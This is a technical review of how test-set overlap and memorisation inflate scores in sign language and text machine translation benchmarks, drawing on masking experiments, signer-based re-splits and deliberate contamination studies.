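Mouthing, where signers silently form words with their lips, may also contribute. It is common, and a model could learn to read it. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the PHOENIX14T signers are hearing interpreters who sometimes followed German grammar, and that the glosses record mouthing. A model that read German words from the lips would be using the video, and this would explain why masking the face lowers BLEU more than masking the hands.

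The masks follow the outline of the hand, so they may still reveal its shape. When Ranum and colleagues used rectangles instead, the models kept a share of their scores that was about ten percentage points lower, but the pattern was the same.

When noise replaces the visual information, much of the BLEU score that remains comes from function words, such as articles and prepositions. These words provide 37% of the models' BLEU scores, although many of them have no separate sign. On PHOENIX14T, the models given noise still produced 69% as many correct function words as before, but at most 16% as many correct content words. The QA score depends almost entirely on content words.

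The masking results are for whole test sets, so they don't show which sentences keep their scores. If models keep their scores by remembering training sentences, masking should lower scores much less for near-duplicates of those sentences than for unfamiliar sentences of the same length. Calculating the masked scores separately by similarity to the training data would test this without training a new model.

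### Comparing with a system that has not seen the test sentences

Another way to measure difficulty is to run a second system whose training data doesn't overlap with the test set. If it also scores lower on the same sentences, those sentences are probably harder. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, where they compared PaLM, Google's large language model, with Google Translate.

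PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens of mostly English text, with no translations added on purpose. Vilar and colleagues counted a test sentence as overlapping if 15 consecutive tokens of its English reference, or the whole reference if it was shorter, occurred in that text. About 20% of a 2016 German–English test set and 31% of a 2014 French–English one overlapped. The remaining sentences formed the "clean" subsets. The scores are in BLEU.

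| Test set | System | All sentences | Clean | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | PaLM | 46.1 | 43.5 | 54.9 |
| German–English | Google Translate | 47.6 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| French–English | PaLM | 43.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| French–English | Google Translate | 43.1 | 42.1 | 44.8 |

PaLM's score fell by 2.6 points when the overlapping German–English sentences were gone, which looks like the benefit it had gained from them. But Google Translate's score fell by 2.1 points on the same subset. Only the difference counts as an effect of overlap:

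$$(46.1-43.5)-(47.6-45.5)=0.5$$

By this calculation, difficulty accounts for about four fifths of the fall in PaLM's score. The effect of overlap on the French–English test set was 0.7 points. Length can't explain why the clean German–English sentences were harder, because they averaged 23.8 tokens and the overlapping ones 23.0. Vilar and colleagues had no simple explanation for the difference in difficulty.

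The effect is larger on the overlapping sentences than on the total score, because most of the sentences in both test sets don't overlap. Google Translate beat PaLM by 2.0 points on the clean German–English sentences and by 0.4 on the overlapping ones, a change of 1.6 points in PaLM's favour. On French–English, the change was 1.4 points.

These estimates assume that Google Translate had not trained on the test sentences, which Vilar and colleagues learned through personal communication and did not check. They also assume that both systems would have lost the same number of points on the harder sentences if neither had seen any of the test set. Experiments that deliberately plant test sentences in the training data avoid both assumptions.

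The half-point effect can't be carried over to PHOENIX14T, because a small sign language model goes through the same 7,096 training sentences many times, while the overlapping sentences were a tiny part of PaLM's training data. The method would still be useful, but it needs a second system that can translate German Sign Language reasonably well without having trained on PHOENIX14T. In the tests for *SLU-2K*, the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.01 and 0.61 BLEU on PHOENIX14T, which is far too low to show which sentences are easy.

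### Are weather forecasts easier to understand?

PHOENIX14T may also be easier as a whole, whichever sentences repeat. *SLU-2K* provides evidence for this. With a gloss-free system called MMSTL, 75% of questions were answered correctly on PHOENIX14T and 57% on CSL-Daily. The system's published BLEU scores are much closer, at 25.73 and 21.11, so BLEU's preference for exact wording can't be the only reason that systems do better on PHOENIX14T.

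The benchmark has 1,373 questions for PHOENIX14T and 977 for CSL-Daily. Language models wrote and filtered them, and 20 people rated more than a fifth of them. The average ratings were 4.80 and 4.69 out of 5, so poor questions probably don't explain the gap. The mix of questions differs, because only PHOENIX14T has questions about weather conditions and only CSL-Daily has questions about actions, objects and people. But MMSTL did better on PHOENIX14T even in the three categories the datasets share.

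| Type of question | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 67.7% | 62.9% |
| Times | 84.2% | 60.3% |
| Numbers | 77.6% | 25.3% |

The results are fairly close for places but very far apart for numbers. This may be because numbers in weather forecasts are mostly temperatures, dates and altitudes within a familiar range, while numbers in everyday conversation are harder to predict.

The questions don't distinguish easy content from recalled content. A model that correctly recalls "above 300 metres" from training also gets the number right, and the SLU-2K results aren't broken down by how closely the test sentences resemble training sentences. Results from one system are also limited evidence for a claim about the datasets. The results for the six models that Ranum and colleagues tested are more varied.

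| Model | BLEU-4, PHOENIX14T | BLEU-4, CSL-Daily | QA, PHOENIX14T | QA, CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2RL | 21.2 | 7.0 | 52.6% | 11.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 12.0 | 56.2% | 27.1% |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 16.9 | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 10.9 | 53.5% | 22.7% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 10.9 | 53.8% | 21.2% |
| SingleStream | 23.5 | 28.2 | 65.5% | 61.6% |

All five gloss-free models got much more of the content right on PHOENIX14T than on CSL-Daily. GFSLT-VLP's BLEU score was about twice as high on PHOENIX14T as on CSL-Daily, and the gap was slightly wider in QA. SingleStream, which learned from glosses, did almost as well on CSL-Daily as on PHOENIX14T, and its BLEU score was higher on CSL-Daily. How much easier PHOENIX14T is must therefore depend on the model, and it may be hardly easier for a system that recognises individual signs well. The C2RL figures for CSL-Daily need caution, because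 its developers reported 21.6 BLEU and the released copy got only 7.0.

In the table, SingleStream's BLEU score on PHOENIX14T is just below CiCo's, but its accuracy on the questions is 9.3 percentage points higher. The five gloss-free models are too close together to rank on content.

Scores on unfamiliar sentences give a rough check on whether overlap explains the whole difference between PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily. The six models' average QA score is about 56% on PHOENIX14T and 31% on CSL-Daily. Multiplying each average by the share of the score that remains on the tenth of sentences least like the training set gives about 32% and 15%. PHOENIX14T is still well ahead, so its content is probably easier for these models. However, the calculation is approximate, and even the least familiar weather sentences in PHOENIX14T share words and phrases with the training set.

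### Tokenisation, references and translated text

BLEU scores can also depend on how researchers prepare the text. In an extreme example from Müller and colleagues, the same gloss output scored 25.61 with the scoring software's usual word-splitting and 10.18 without it. The software had split symbols such as the dollar sign from the glosses and counted them as separate matches. Müller and colleagues also reviewed 14 papers that translated to or from glosses, and ten did not explain their BLEU calculation fully enough. Researchers also tended to copy scores from earlier papers without knowing whether they had been calculated the same way.

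Capital letters have a smaller effect. When Post ignored them, one English–German system's score rose from 26.6 to 27.2. PHOENIX14T's references are already in lower case, which may help its scores slightly. CSL-Daily benefits from being scored by character. Many Chinese words have two characters, so one correct word can produce two single-character matches and a matching pair. Its references also keep their punctuation, which adds some easy matches. Character scoring and punctuation should both raise CSL-Daily's scores, so they can't explain why most systems score lower on it.

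The number of references can affect scores far more. When Yazdani and colleagues added ten paraphrases to each PHOENIX14T reference, the score for TwoStream-SLT's reworded outputs rose from 12.7 to 34.2. Post notes that older Arabic–English and Chinese–English test sets had four references per sentence, and that systems scored in the high 40s on them. PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily both have one reference per clip, so their scores can be compared with each other in this respect, but not with those older results.

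Text that is itself a translation tends to be easier to translate. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, studied news test sets in 17 translation directions. In these sets, people had translated about half the source sentences from the target language. Human raters scored the best system's output higher on this half than on the other half in every direction, although the difference was nearly zero for Russian–English in 2018. For English–Turkish in 2017, the difference was 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Human ratings don't show how much BLEU would change.

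The signing in PHOENIX14T is also a translation, because the interpreters worked from spoken German during live broadcasts. Where they followed German word order, the signing may be easier to translate back into German. Müller and colleagues add that the interpreters sometimes left out information to keep up. The German reference can therefore contain details missing from the video, which a model can only produce by guessing or recalling what forecasts usually say. Overlap with the training sentences would be especially useful for producing these details, even to a model that understood every sign.

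## Dividing the same data differently and scoring again

When researchers group test sentences by their similarity to the training data, they compare scores on different sentences, so another difference, such as length, could explain the results. They can avoid part of this problem by dividing the same dataset into training and test sets in a different way. This changes the overlap but keeps the language, subject and model design the same, so those can't explain a jump in the score.

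A new split is still an imperfect experiment, because it usually changes the test sentences and the size of the training set as well as the overlap. It is also slow, since every split needs a newly trained model. Artiaga and colleagues re-split PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily to measure how well models translate signers who are not in the training data. On one graphics processor, their slower models took about a week to train for each new PHOENIX14T split and two weeks for each CSL-Daily split. The new CSL-Daily splits also put nearly every test sentence into the training set, so the study tested the effect of overlap as well.

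### Testing on one signer at a time

Artiaga and colleagues divided each dataset once per signer. In each division, called a fold, they tested on all of that signer's clips, used a second signer's clips for development and trained on everyone else's. PHOENIX14T has nine signers and so nine folds, and CSL-Daily has ten.

They tested the gloss-free models GFSLT-VLP, SignCL and GASLT with the developers' original settings. SignCL is GFSLT-VLP with one addition, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Gloss-free Sign Language Translation by Reducing Representation Density*. The addition trains the model to represent neighbouring video frames more similarly and distant frames less similarly, so that it confuses fewer signs. GASLT is weaker and scores 15.74 on the standard split of PHOENIX14T.

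The clip counts confirm that the standard splits aren't signer-independent, although Alkain and colleagues describe them that way. In PHOENIX14T, the three signers with the fewest clips have 47, 95 and 269, and the next has 683, so no combination of whole signers adds up to the test set's 642 clips. The same is true of CSL-Daily, where the two signers with the fewest clips have 771 and 993 and the standard test set has 1,176.

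### CSL-Daily with nearly every test sentence in training

CSL-Daily has several recordings of almost every sentence. *Selective Contrastive Learning For Gloss Free Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports 4,850 texts with three videos and only 45 with one, while 6,811 texts in PHOENIX14T have a single video. According to Zhou and colleagues, no signer recorded the same CSL-Daily sentence twice. Holding out one signer therefore leaves other signers' recordings of the same sentences in the training set.

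The table gives BLEU-4 for the five folds with SignCL results.

| Test signer | Training clips | Test sentences also in training | Test sentences with three or more signers | SignCL | GASLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,490 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 35.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 18,330 | 99.9% | 49.4% | 48.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 17,390 | 100% | 99.5% | 57.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 17,293 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 68.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 18,338 | 100% | 99.2% | 79.6 | 4.5 |

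SignCL averages 58.0 on these folds. On the standard split, its developers reported 16.16, and *RVLF* (2025), one of the strongest gloss-free systems, scored 26.71. The test signers in the folds did not appear in SignCL's training data, which should have made the folds harder than the standard split. Yet SignCL's score more than doubled on the worst fold and rose almost fivefold on the best. The clips all come from the same dataset, so a difference in language or subject cannot explain the increase.

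The number of copies of a sentence in training probably matters too. Signer 1 has 7,391 clips, more than a third of the dataset, and is almost certainly the senior signer who recorded the sentences first. (One of the study's tables swaps the development and test sizes, which makes these clips look like signer 2's.) In the fold that tests signer 2, signer 1's clips were the development data, so a sentence with three recordings had only one left for training. In the fold that tests signer 3, half of the sentences had at most two signers, which also left at most one copy for training. SignCL scored lowest on these two folds. In the other three, most sentences should have had two copies left, and the scores were 58 to 80. Five folds, each with a different test signer, are too few to be sure of this pattern.

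GASLT gained nothing from the same repeated sentences. It averaged 3.63 over all ten folds, compared with 4.07 on the standard split. It got a few sentences exactly right, including "Without water and air, no living thing can survive", which five people had signed. More often it produced unrelated short questions, such as "Where is the subway station?" GASLT's low score on the standard split suggests that it recognises too little of the signing to pick out the right sentence.

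Artiaga and colleagues give SignCL's score on the standard split as 22.62, which conflicts with the 16.16 above. Ye and colleagues report 22.62 as the BLEU-3 score, which counts sequences of up to three words or characters, and 16.16 as the BLEU-4 score. Artiaga and colleagues put both numbers one column too far along, so 16.16 appears as the score for ROUGE-L, a different measure on which SignCL scored 48.92.

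Even the baseline of 16.16 may be too high. Sincan, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation: An Unbiased Evaluation of Progress in the Field*, rebuilt several gloss-free models in one codebase and got 11.22 with SignCL's method. They suspect that their smaller training batches, 8 clips instead of 128, weakened it, but Ranum and colleagues got a similar score, 10.9, from a released copy of the model. If the baseline is lower, the rise on the signer folds is larger.

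According to the study's abstract, "common splits" of CSL-Daily can place identical sentences in both training and test. Splitting the 20,654 clips by signer does this and makes the overlap nearly complete, but the standard split has only two such test sentences. A claim that a dataset has high or low overlap therefore needs to name the split.

The abstract also suggests that all three models were tested on both datasets, but the CSL-Daily results unfortunately leave out GFSLT-VLP, which has the most complete results on the standard splits.

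### PHOENIX14T with unfamiliar signers

On PHOENIX14T, splitting by signer creates hardly any exact overlap, because most sentences have only one recording. All three models scored much lower on this split than on the standard one. In the table, repeated sentences are distinct test sentences that also occur in training, and scores are BLEU-4.

| Test signer | Test clips | Training clips | Repeated sentences | GFSLT-VLP | GASLT | SignCL |
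|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,191 | 5,100 | 1.5% | 6.7 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 95 | 5,971 | 3.3% | 8.5 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 683 | 5,641 | 2.2% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1,207 | 6,367 | 1.4% | 13.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1,933 | 5,458 | 1.0% | 11.9 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 47 | 7,003 | 2.2% | 17.3 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 866 | 7,344 | 2.4% | 9.2 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 966 | 7,022 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
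| 9 | 269 | 7,893 | 2.6% | 14.0 | 13.4 | 4.8 |
| Mean of the folds | | | | 10.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Mean weighted by test clips | | | | 9.4 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Standard split | 642 | 7,096 | | 21.4 | 15.7 | 22.7 |

In their abstract, Artiaga and colleagues give each model's score on a single fold rather than these means: 3.59 for GFSLT-VLP, 8.26 for GASLT and 3.66 for SignCL. The fold differs for each model, and the one for GFSLT-VLP is its worst of the nine. By these scores, GFSLT-VLP loses 83% of its score with a new signer and scores less than half as much as GASLT. On average, it loses 51% and the two models are level.

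The plain mean also has a weakness, because it gives signer 6, with 47 clips, as much weight as signer 1, with 2,191. GFSLT-VLP got its best score on those 47 clips. Weighting the folds by size lowers its mean by about a point.

Some of the low scores look like failed training runs. GFSLT-VLP scored 3.6 on signer 8, but GASLT scored 10.1 on the same clips, about its usual level, so the signer can't be unusually hard to understand. On this fold, GFSLT-VLP kept producing the forecast for Wednesday the twenty-sixth of November, even for a sentence about mild air and strong winds at the weekend. GFSLT-VLP's mean without signer 8 is 11.4.

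SignCL did badly on every fold. With signer 1, nearly all its outputs were versions of the forecast for Saturday the twenty-ninth of November. Its mean score of 4.2 is lower than the 7.3 that five gloss-free models still scored when Ranum and colleagues covered the hands and face of familiar signers. Unfamiliar signers alone probably don't explain this, since SignCL translated new signers on CSL-Daily very well when it had seen their sentences. An appendix to the study states that SignCL significantly outperforms the other two models on new signers, but it actually does significantly worse.

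GFSLT-VLP and GASLT are therefore the better evidence. Their baselines on the standard split come from the developers' papers rather than new runs, but the GFSLT-VLP baseline is reliable. Sincan and colleagues trained their version of it three times on PHOENIX14T and averaged 21.97.

### How much of the fall is due to the signers?

GFSLT-VLP's fall of about 11 points reflects several changes. The signers are new, the test sentences are different, and most folds have less training data than the standard split. The amount of near-duplicate text may also have changed, but Artiaga and colleagues did not measure it.

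Less training data can't be the main reason for the low scores. The fold for signer 9 had 7,893 training clips, 11% more than the standard split, but GFSLT-VLP scored only 14.0 on it. The fold for signer 7 also had slightly more clips, and there it scored 9.2.

Losing exact repeats can't explain much either. The table's percentages count distinct sentences, while the 5% usually given for the standard split counts clips, so they aren't directly comparable. The study's counts imply that between 1.6% and about 4% of clips across the nine folds had an exact match in training. Exact repeats therefore became rarer, though perhaps only slightly, and they are mostly short sentences with little weight in corpus BLEU. Across the folds, the percentage of repeated sentences is almost uncorrelated with GFSLT-VLP's score (0.05).

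Near-duplicates are harder to rule out, since they are far more common in PHOENIX14T than exact repeats. There is some reason to expect that they survived the new split, because the German text comes from the weather presenters, not the interpreters who signed it, so stock phrases should occur in every interpreter's clips. But test sentences have fewer chances of a close match when the training set shrinks by a quarter, as it did for signers 1 and 5. Calculating training-likeness for each fold would answer this question without training any models or using the videos. If the average stayed near the 78 of the standard split, a loss of overlap could hardly be the cause.

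Artiaga and colleagues found no consistent link between sentence length and the scores. Signer 2 had the largest share of very short sentences, at 44%, but GFSLT-VLP scored below its average on that signer's clips. Other properties of the sentences could still have affected the scores, because no model trained on the standard split was scored on the same test clips.

The most likely main cause is that the models depend on familiar signers, but overlap may still matter because an unfamiliar signer can prevent a model from recalling training sentences as well as from translating. GFSLT-VLP may have lost points mainly on stock phrases, mainly on unusual sentences, or on both. Grouping the sentences in each fold by how closely they resemble training sentences, then scoring each group separately, would show which. GASLT still got some formulaic sentences right. For signer 9, it correctly produced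 the sentences announcing the forecasts for Saturday the thirteenth of February and Tuesday the seventh of July.

GFSLT-VLP beats GASLT by 5.7 points on the standard split but by only 0.3 on new signers, and the smaller difference is not statistically significant. Its lead on the standard split may come from familiarity with the signers or from better recall of the text, but either way it does not carry over to new signers.

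### Leaving whole sentences out of training

A cleaner test of overlap would compare two test sets that both have new signers, with new sentences in only one of them. *FluentSigners-50* (Mukushev, Ubingazhibov and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset that allows this. Fifty people who use Kazakh-Russian Sign Language daily each recorded the same 173 everyday sentences five times, mostly at home on phones or webcams, producing 43,250 clips with a vocabulary of only 278 words.

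The first of their three splits trains on recordings of 40 people and tests on new signers. Every test sentence appears in 200 training recordings. The second split trains on adults and tests on children and teenagers. The third also tests on new signers, but only on ten sentences left out of the training set. The individual signs in those ten sentences appear in other training sentences.

They tested TSPNet, a gloss-free translation model that analyses the video in segments of several lengths. In the table, BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches, BLEU-2 adds matching word pairs, and so on.

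| Test | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signers, familiar sentences | 20.3 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Young signers, familiar sentences | 14.2 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| New signers, new sentences | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| PHOENIX14T, standard split | 36.1 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 13.4 |

The score falls from 16.0 to 2.0 when the sentences are new. Unlike with the PHOENIX14T folds, unfamiliar signers can't explain the drop, because both tests use them.

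The four BLEU scores also suggest that the model got its 16 points by outputting whole training sentences. On familiar sentences, its BLEU-4 is almost as high as its BLEU-1, as expected if each output matches the reference at either every n-gram length or almost none. On PHOENIX14T, the same model gets many more single words right, but its BLEU-4 is nearly two thirds lower than its BLEU-1 because it often combines correct words in the wrong way.

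A separate system that recognises signs without translating them performed better on new sentences than the translation model. Its word error rate (mistakes per hundred labels) rose from 24.9 to 52.0, so it still recognised a fair number of the signs. The models and measures differ, but the result suggests that the translation model has more trouble with new combinations of signs than with the signs themselves.

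The size of the drop is specific to this dataset. A model trained on only 163 different sentences has little chance to learn how to form new ones, so a larger dataset should produce a smaller drop. Ten test sentences are also a very small sample, even though Mukushev and colleagues repeated the test on five folds.

Scores can be very high when a dataset's sentences come from a short list. The Greek Sign Language dataset (GSL) has a little over 300 different sentences, recorded many times. In *Multilingual Sign Language Translation with Unified Datasets and Pose-Based Transformers*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the positions of points on the body. It scored 94.38 on GSL, while the same design scored 9.56 on PHOENIX14T. Training it on four sign languages together, then on each one separately, raised the scores slightly, to 95.12 on GSL and 9.71 on PHOENIX14T.

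A BLEU score of 94 means that the model reproduced almost every reference word for word. GSL has only about 300 different sentences, so translation amounts to choosing the right one. GSL's creators published two splits, one that tests on a new signer and one that tests on new sentences. Dal Bianco and colleagues do not say which they used, but a score this high would be very surprising on new sentences. They suggest that GSL's constrained phrasing may partly explain the result.

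Having few distinct sentences doesn't guarantee a high score. FluentSigners-50 has even fewer than GSL, yet TSPNet scored only 16.0 on the sentences that also appear in training. The GSL results came from a different model, and home recordings on 50 people's own devices are probably much harder to tell apart than studio recordings.

### Text datasets with the repeats removed

In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) found training sentences in the test data of a popular German–English text translation dataset, which covers legal, medical and software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They made a new split without duplicates, which reduced the Koran training set from around half a million sentence pairs to about 18,000.

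The reduction was so large because the Koran has only about 6,200 verses, and the collection pairs many German translations of each verse with many English ones. Even 18,000 pairs average nearly three per verse, so most test verses probably still have a differently worded version in training. Removing identical strings doesn't remove this overlap. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare, because the new model has far less training text.

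Parliamentary records raise a different problem, because members really do use the same phrases every day. Joanis and colleagues (2020) prepared the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, in northern Canada, as a dataset of about 1.3 million sentence pairs in Inuktitut and English. They released two versions of the development and test sets, one in full and one without repeated sentences. Scoring one trained system on both versions takes little effort and keeps the training data fixed, but it again compares results on different sets of sentences.

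Removing the repeats from the training set instead keeps the test sentences the same. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) did this with web text in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They found that overlap with the training data affected more than 4% of the validation text in standard datasets, and that models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. A similar experiment on a translation dataset would remove every close match to a test sentence from one copy of the training set, remove the same number of unrelated sentences from a second copy, and train one model on each. Both models would have the same amount of training data and the same test, so the difference between their scores would measure the effect of overlap much more directly than a split by signer can.

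## Language models whose training data are not fully known

Researchers can remove or count close matches to a test sentence only if they can search the training data. For most large language models, nobody outside the company that built the model can do this. Developers train on trillions of tokens of web text and often describe it only in general terms. Outsiders can instead train their own model with test sentences planted in its data, look for signs that an existing model has memorised test sentences, or test the model on text written after its training ended.

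### Planting test sentences on purpose

Kocyigit and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), on the same 325 billion tokens. English web text made up 60% of the data, web text in eight other languages 35%, and translated sentence pairs 5%. The researchers took the test items from WMT 2023 and first discarded those that already matched the training data.

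They then saved each model partway through training and continued from there with data in which test items replaced less than 5% of the examples in a batch. This took less than half the computation of training every model from scratch. The clean and contaminated models also shared their starting weights and most of their data, which reduced chance differences between them.

The researchers added to the training data the source sentence alone, the translation alone, or both together in the test's format. They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread the items evenly between 30% and 90%. The paper counts 42 conditions for each model size, including some variations in format, but its conclusion gives 46.

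Adding both the source sentences and their translations to the training data raised scores in nearly every case, by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. The table shows the average change over the 13 translation directions in the paper's appendix, for items added 90% of the way through training.

| Copies of each item | 1B model, both sides | 8B model, both sides | 8B model, source only | 8B model, translation only |
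|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 | −0.3 | +1.1 |

One side alone made little difference even with 100 copies. The largest rise from translations alone was 3.4 points, for English into Czech.

The planted items are also good training material, so part of the rise could be real improvement. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues scored the same models on WMT 2024, which they had not planted in the training data. The appendix gives both scores for English into German, Russian and Ukrainian, and for Czech into Ukrainian. Across these four directions, the 8B model with 100 copies planted late in training gained an average of 16.0 points on WMT 2023 and 2.7 on WMT 2024. About a sixth of the gain therefore carried over to new sentences, though this fraction is approximate because the two test sets differ in difficulty.

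On MetricX, a learned metric where lower is better, the 8B model improved from 3.64 to 2.21 for English into German, so the metric didn't reveal the problem. This makes sense because a correctly recalled reference has the right meaning as well as the right words.

### Timing, format and language

The effect of memorised test items on scores partly fades with further training. When the 8B model was trained on 100 copies of each German–English item early in training, its score jumped to about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Adding the copies late caused a smaller jump but left the final score at 47.6, compared with 33.6 for the model trained without them. Spreading the copies out usually raised the final score most, and is also the most realistic condition because developers normally shuffle their data.

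Many researchers plant test items during fine-tuning, a short extra round of training at the end, when the model has no time to forget them. Their results may therefore exaggerate the effect of a test set that appeared in the original web text.

The effect of leaked test data also depends on its format. Test sets on the web often keep the sources in one file and the references in another. When Kocyigit and colleagues added each source and its translation once, as separate texts, late in training, scores rose more than with the translation alone but less than with matched pairs. The rise was larger if both texts fell in the same training batch. A leaked test set could therefore raise scores by much less than the 30-point maximum.

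Adding test items to the training data barely changed scores for languages the model couldn't read. The researchers added FLORES items in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba with their English translations, and deliberately kept these languages out of the rest of the data. After 100 copies of each item, the 8B model scored 0.7, 1.8 and 1.3 BLEU, respectively, about the same as the model trained without them. Seeing the English translations was not enough, because the model could not tell which one matched a given Wolof sentence.

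The experiment used one starting point and one data order because repeating every condition would have cost too much. Scores for individual languages varied between checkpoints, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. The effect grew with model size, but the models tested are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

### The overlap that was already there

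The number of items removed during cleaning is also evidence of how much overlap occurs naturally. Cleaning removed 681 items from WMT 2023, leaving 9,491, and 900 from FLORES, leaving 2,136. It also removed 162 WMT 2024 items whose source text matched the training data.

Most of the removed WMT 2023 and FLORES items matched on only the source or only the target side. One-sided matches raised scores little in the planted experiments, so most of this natural overlap probably had a small effect on scores.

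The FLORES matches were probably almost all on the English side, since the training data had no intentional text in the other three languages. The total of 900 is exactly three times 300, as expected if the same 300 English sentences matched once for each language. FLORES took its English sentences from public web pages, so the search may have found the original articles rather than a leaked copy of the test.

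### High scores in directions the model never trained on

Bloomz, a multilingual language model with about 7 billion parameters, is a rare case of documented contamination. Its developers listed FLORES among its fine-tuning data. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Bloomz translate 997 FLORES sentences in all 210 directions between 15 languages. As a control, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reported training on FLORES.

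Bloomz scored 87.55 BLEU from English into Tamil. Tan and colleagues tested it on two other test sets to find out whether it was simply very good at Tamil.

| English into | FLORES | PMIndia | Mann-ki-Baat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 75.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Odia | 69.21 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| Tamil | 87.55 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

Bloomz can hardly translate into these languages at all, so nearly the whole FLORES score must come from memory.

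Bloomz's scores depended mostly on the target language. It generally scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages, including English, French and Tamil, but close to zero when translating into Bambara, Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu or Maori. It got moderate scores when translating from Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu, however. Ewe and Maori were not in its training data, but it still scored above 10 when translating from them into a few languages, which was better than Llama.

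FLORES has the same sentences in more than 200 languages, so a model that has memorised one of its Tamil sentences can give it as the right answer whether the source is English, Fon or Maori. The model only has to recognise the source sentence, which takes much less skill than translating it.

The developers of Bloomz didn't specify which directions they had trained on, so some of the 210 may not have been new. Tan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on FLORES themselves. They used 11 languages but trained only on pairs with English on one side, which left 90 of the 110 directions unseen. BLEU rose by up to 16 points in the unseen directions, except in translations into Vietnamese and Swahili.

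COMET, a learned score for similarity of meaning, fell in almost every translation direction at the same time. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some sentences so thoroughly that it got worse at translating the rest. A rise in BLEU with a fall in a learned metric is therefore a warning sign of overlap, but its absence does not rule out overlap, because both kinds of score improved in Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment.

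### Recall from inputs that barely resemble the original

If a model recalls a translation only when it gets the exact source sentence it trained on, changing that sentence should prevent the recall. Tan and colleagues tested this on translation into Tamil, the language with the strongest memorisation. They replaced each source sentence with Llama's translation of the same FLORES sentence from Portuguese, Assamese or Bambara. Llama translates Portuguese well, Assamese poorly and Bambara hardly at all, so the replacements ranged from good paraphrases to nonsense.

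With the versions from Portuguese, Bloomz still scored above 60 for five source languages, including English and Chinese. With the versions from Assamese, it scored 45 to 50 for the same languages, though those versions scored only 10 to 20 BLEU against the originals. One Chinese sentence that Llama produced from Assamese was about tea leaves keeping a safe distance from telepaths, while the original was about two astronauts at a safe distance from a spacecraft's thrusters.

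For Odia, Malayalam and Kikuyu, Bloomz still scored between 20 and 60 on some sets of new sentences that had almost nothing in common with the originals. The versions from Bambara mostly prevented recall.

Similarity to the original didn't reliably predict recall. For Vietnamese, the versions from Portuguese matched the original sentences at 30.8 BLEU and led to a score of 79.4. Ordinary paraphrases were much closer to the originals, at 62.6 BLEU, but led to a score of 62.2. A model may therefore recall a translation even when the test and training sources have low string similarity.

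### Changing the names

Even the worst of Llama's versions often kept names and numbers, so Tan and colleagues wondered whether these triggered the recall. They replaced either one or all of the names, dates and numbers in each of about 640 FLORES sentences. In one, a Brazilian footballer with 53 appearances became an Argentine.

| Change to the source | Fall in BLEU, Bloomz | Fall in BLEU, Llama |
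|---|---|---|
| One name or number replaced | 5–10 | about 5 |
| All replaced | 10–20 | about 10 |

Tan and colleagues recommend using the fall in BLEU to detect memorisation, but the control shows why it isn't enough. They scored the outputs against the original references, which still had the old names. A correct translation about an Argentine loses points against a reference about a Brazilian, whereas a model that reproduced the memorised sentence would lose none. Bloomz lost more points than Llama, but its scores also started much higher and could fall further.

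Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, avoid this problem by changing the reference as well. They took 200 FLORES sentences and had a language model rewrite each one to be set in another place, using local people, organisations and customs but keeping the sentence structure. Someone who had lived there then checked both the source and the English translation. They did this for 27 combinations of language and place, and tested 32 models with public weights on translation into English.

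Most models scored within about two points of their original result. Two fell much further.

| Model | Original FLORES | Rewritten sentences | Average change, matched by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 53.2 | 45.6 | −9.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 50.5 | 44.5 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 37.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 43.3 | 44.4 | +0.9 |

On the original sentences, Seed-X and Aya beat all the other models, including one with about 15 times as many parameters, but they scored about the same as that larger model on the rewritten sentences.

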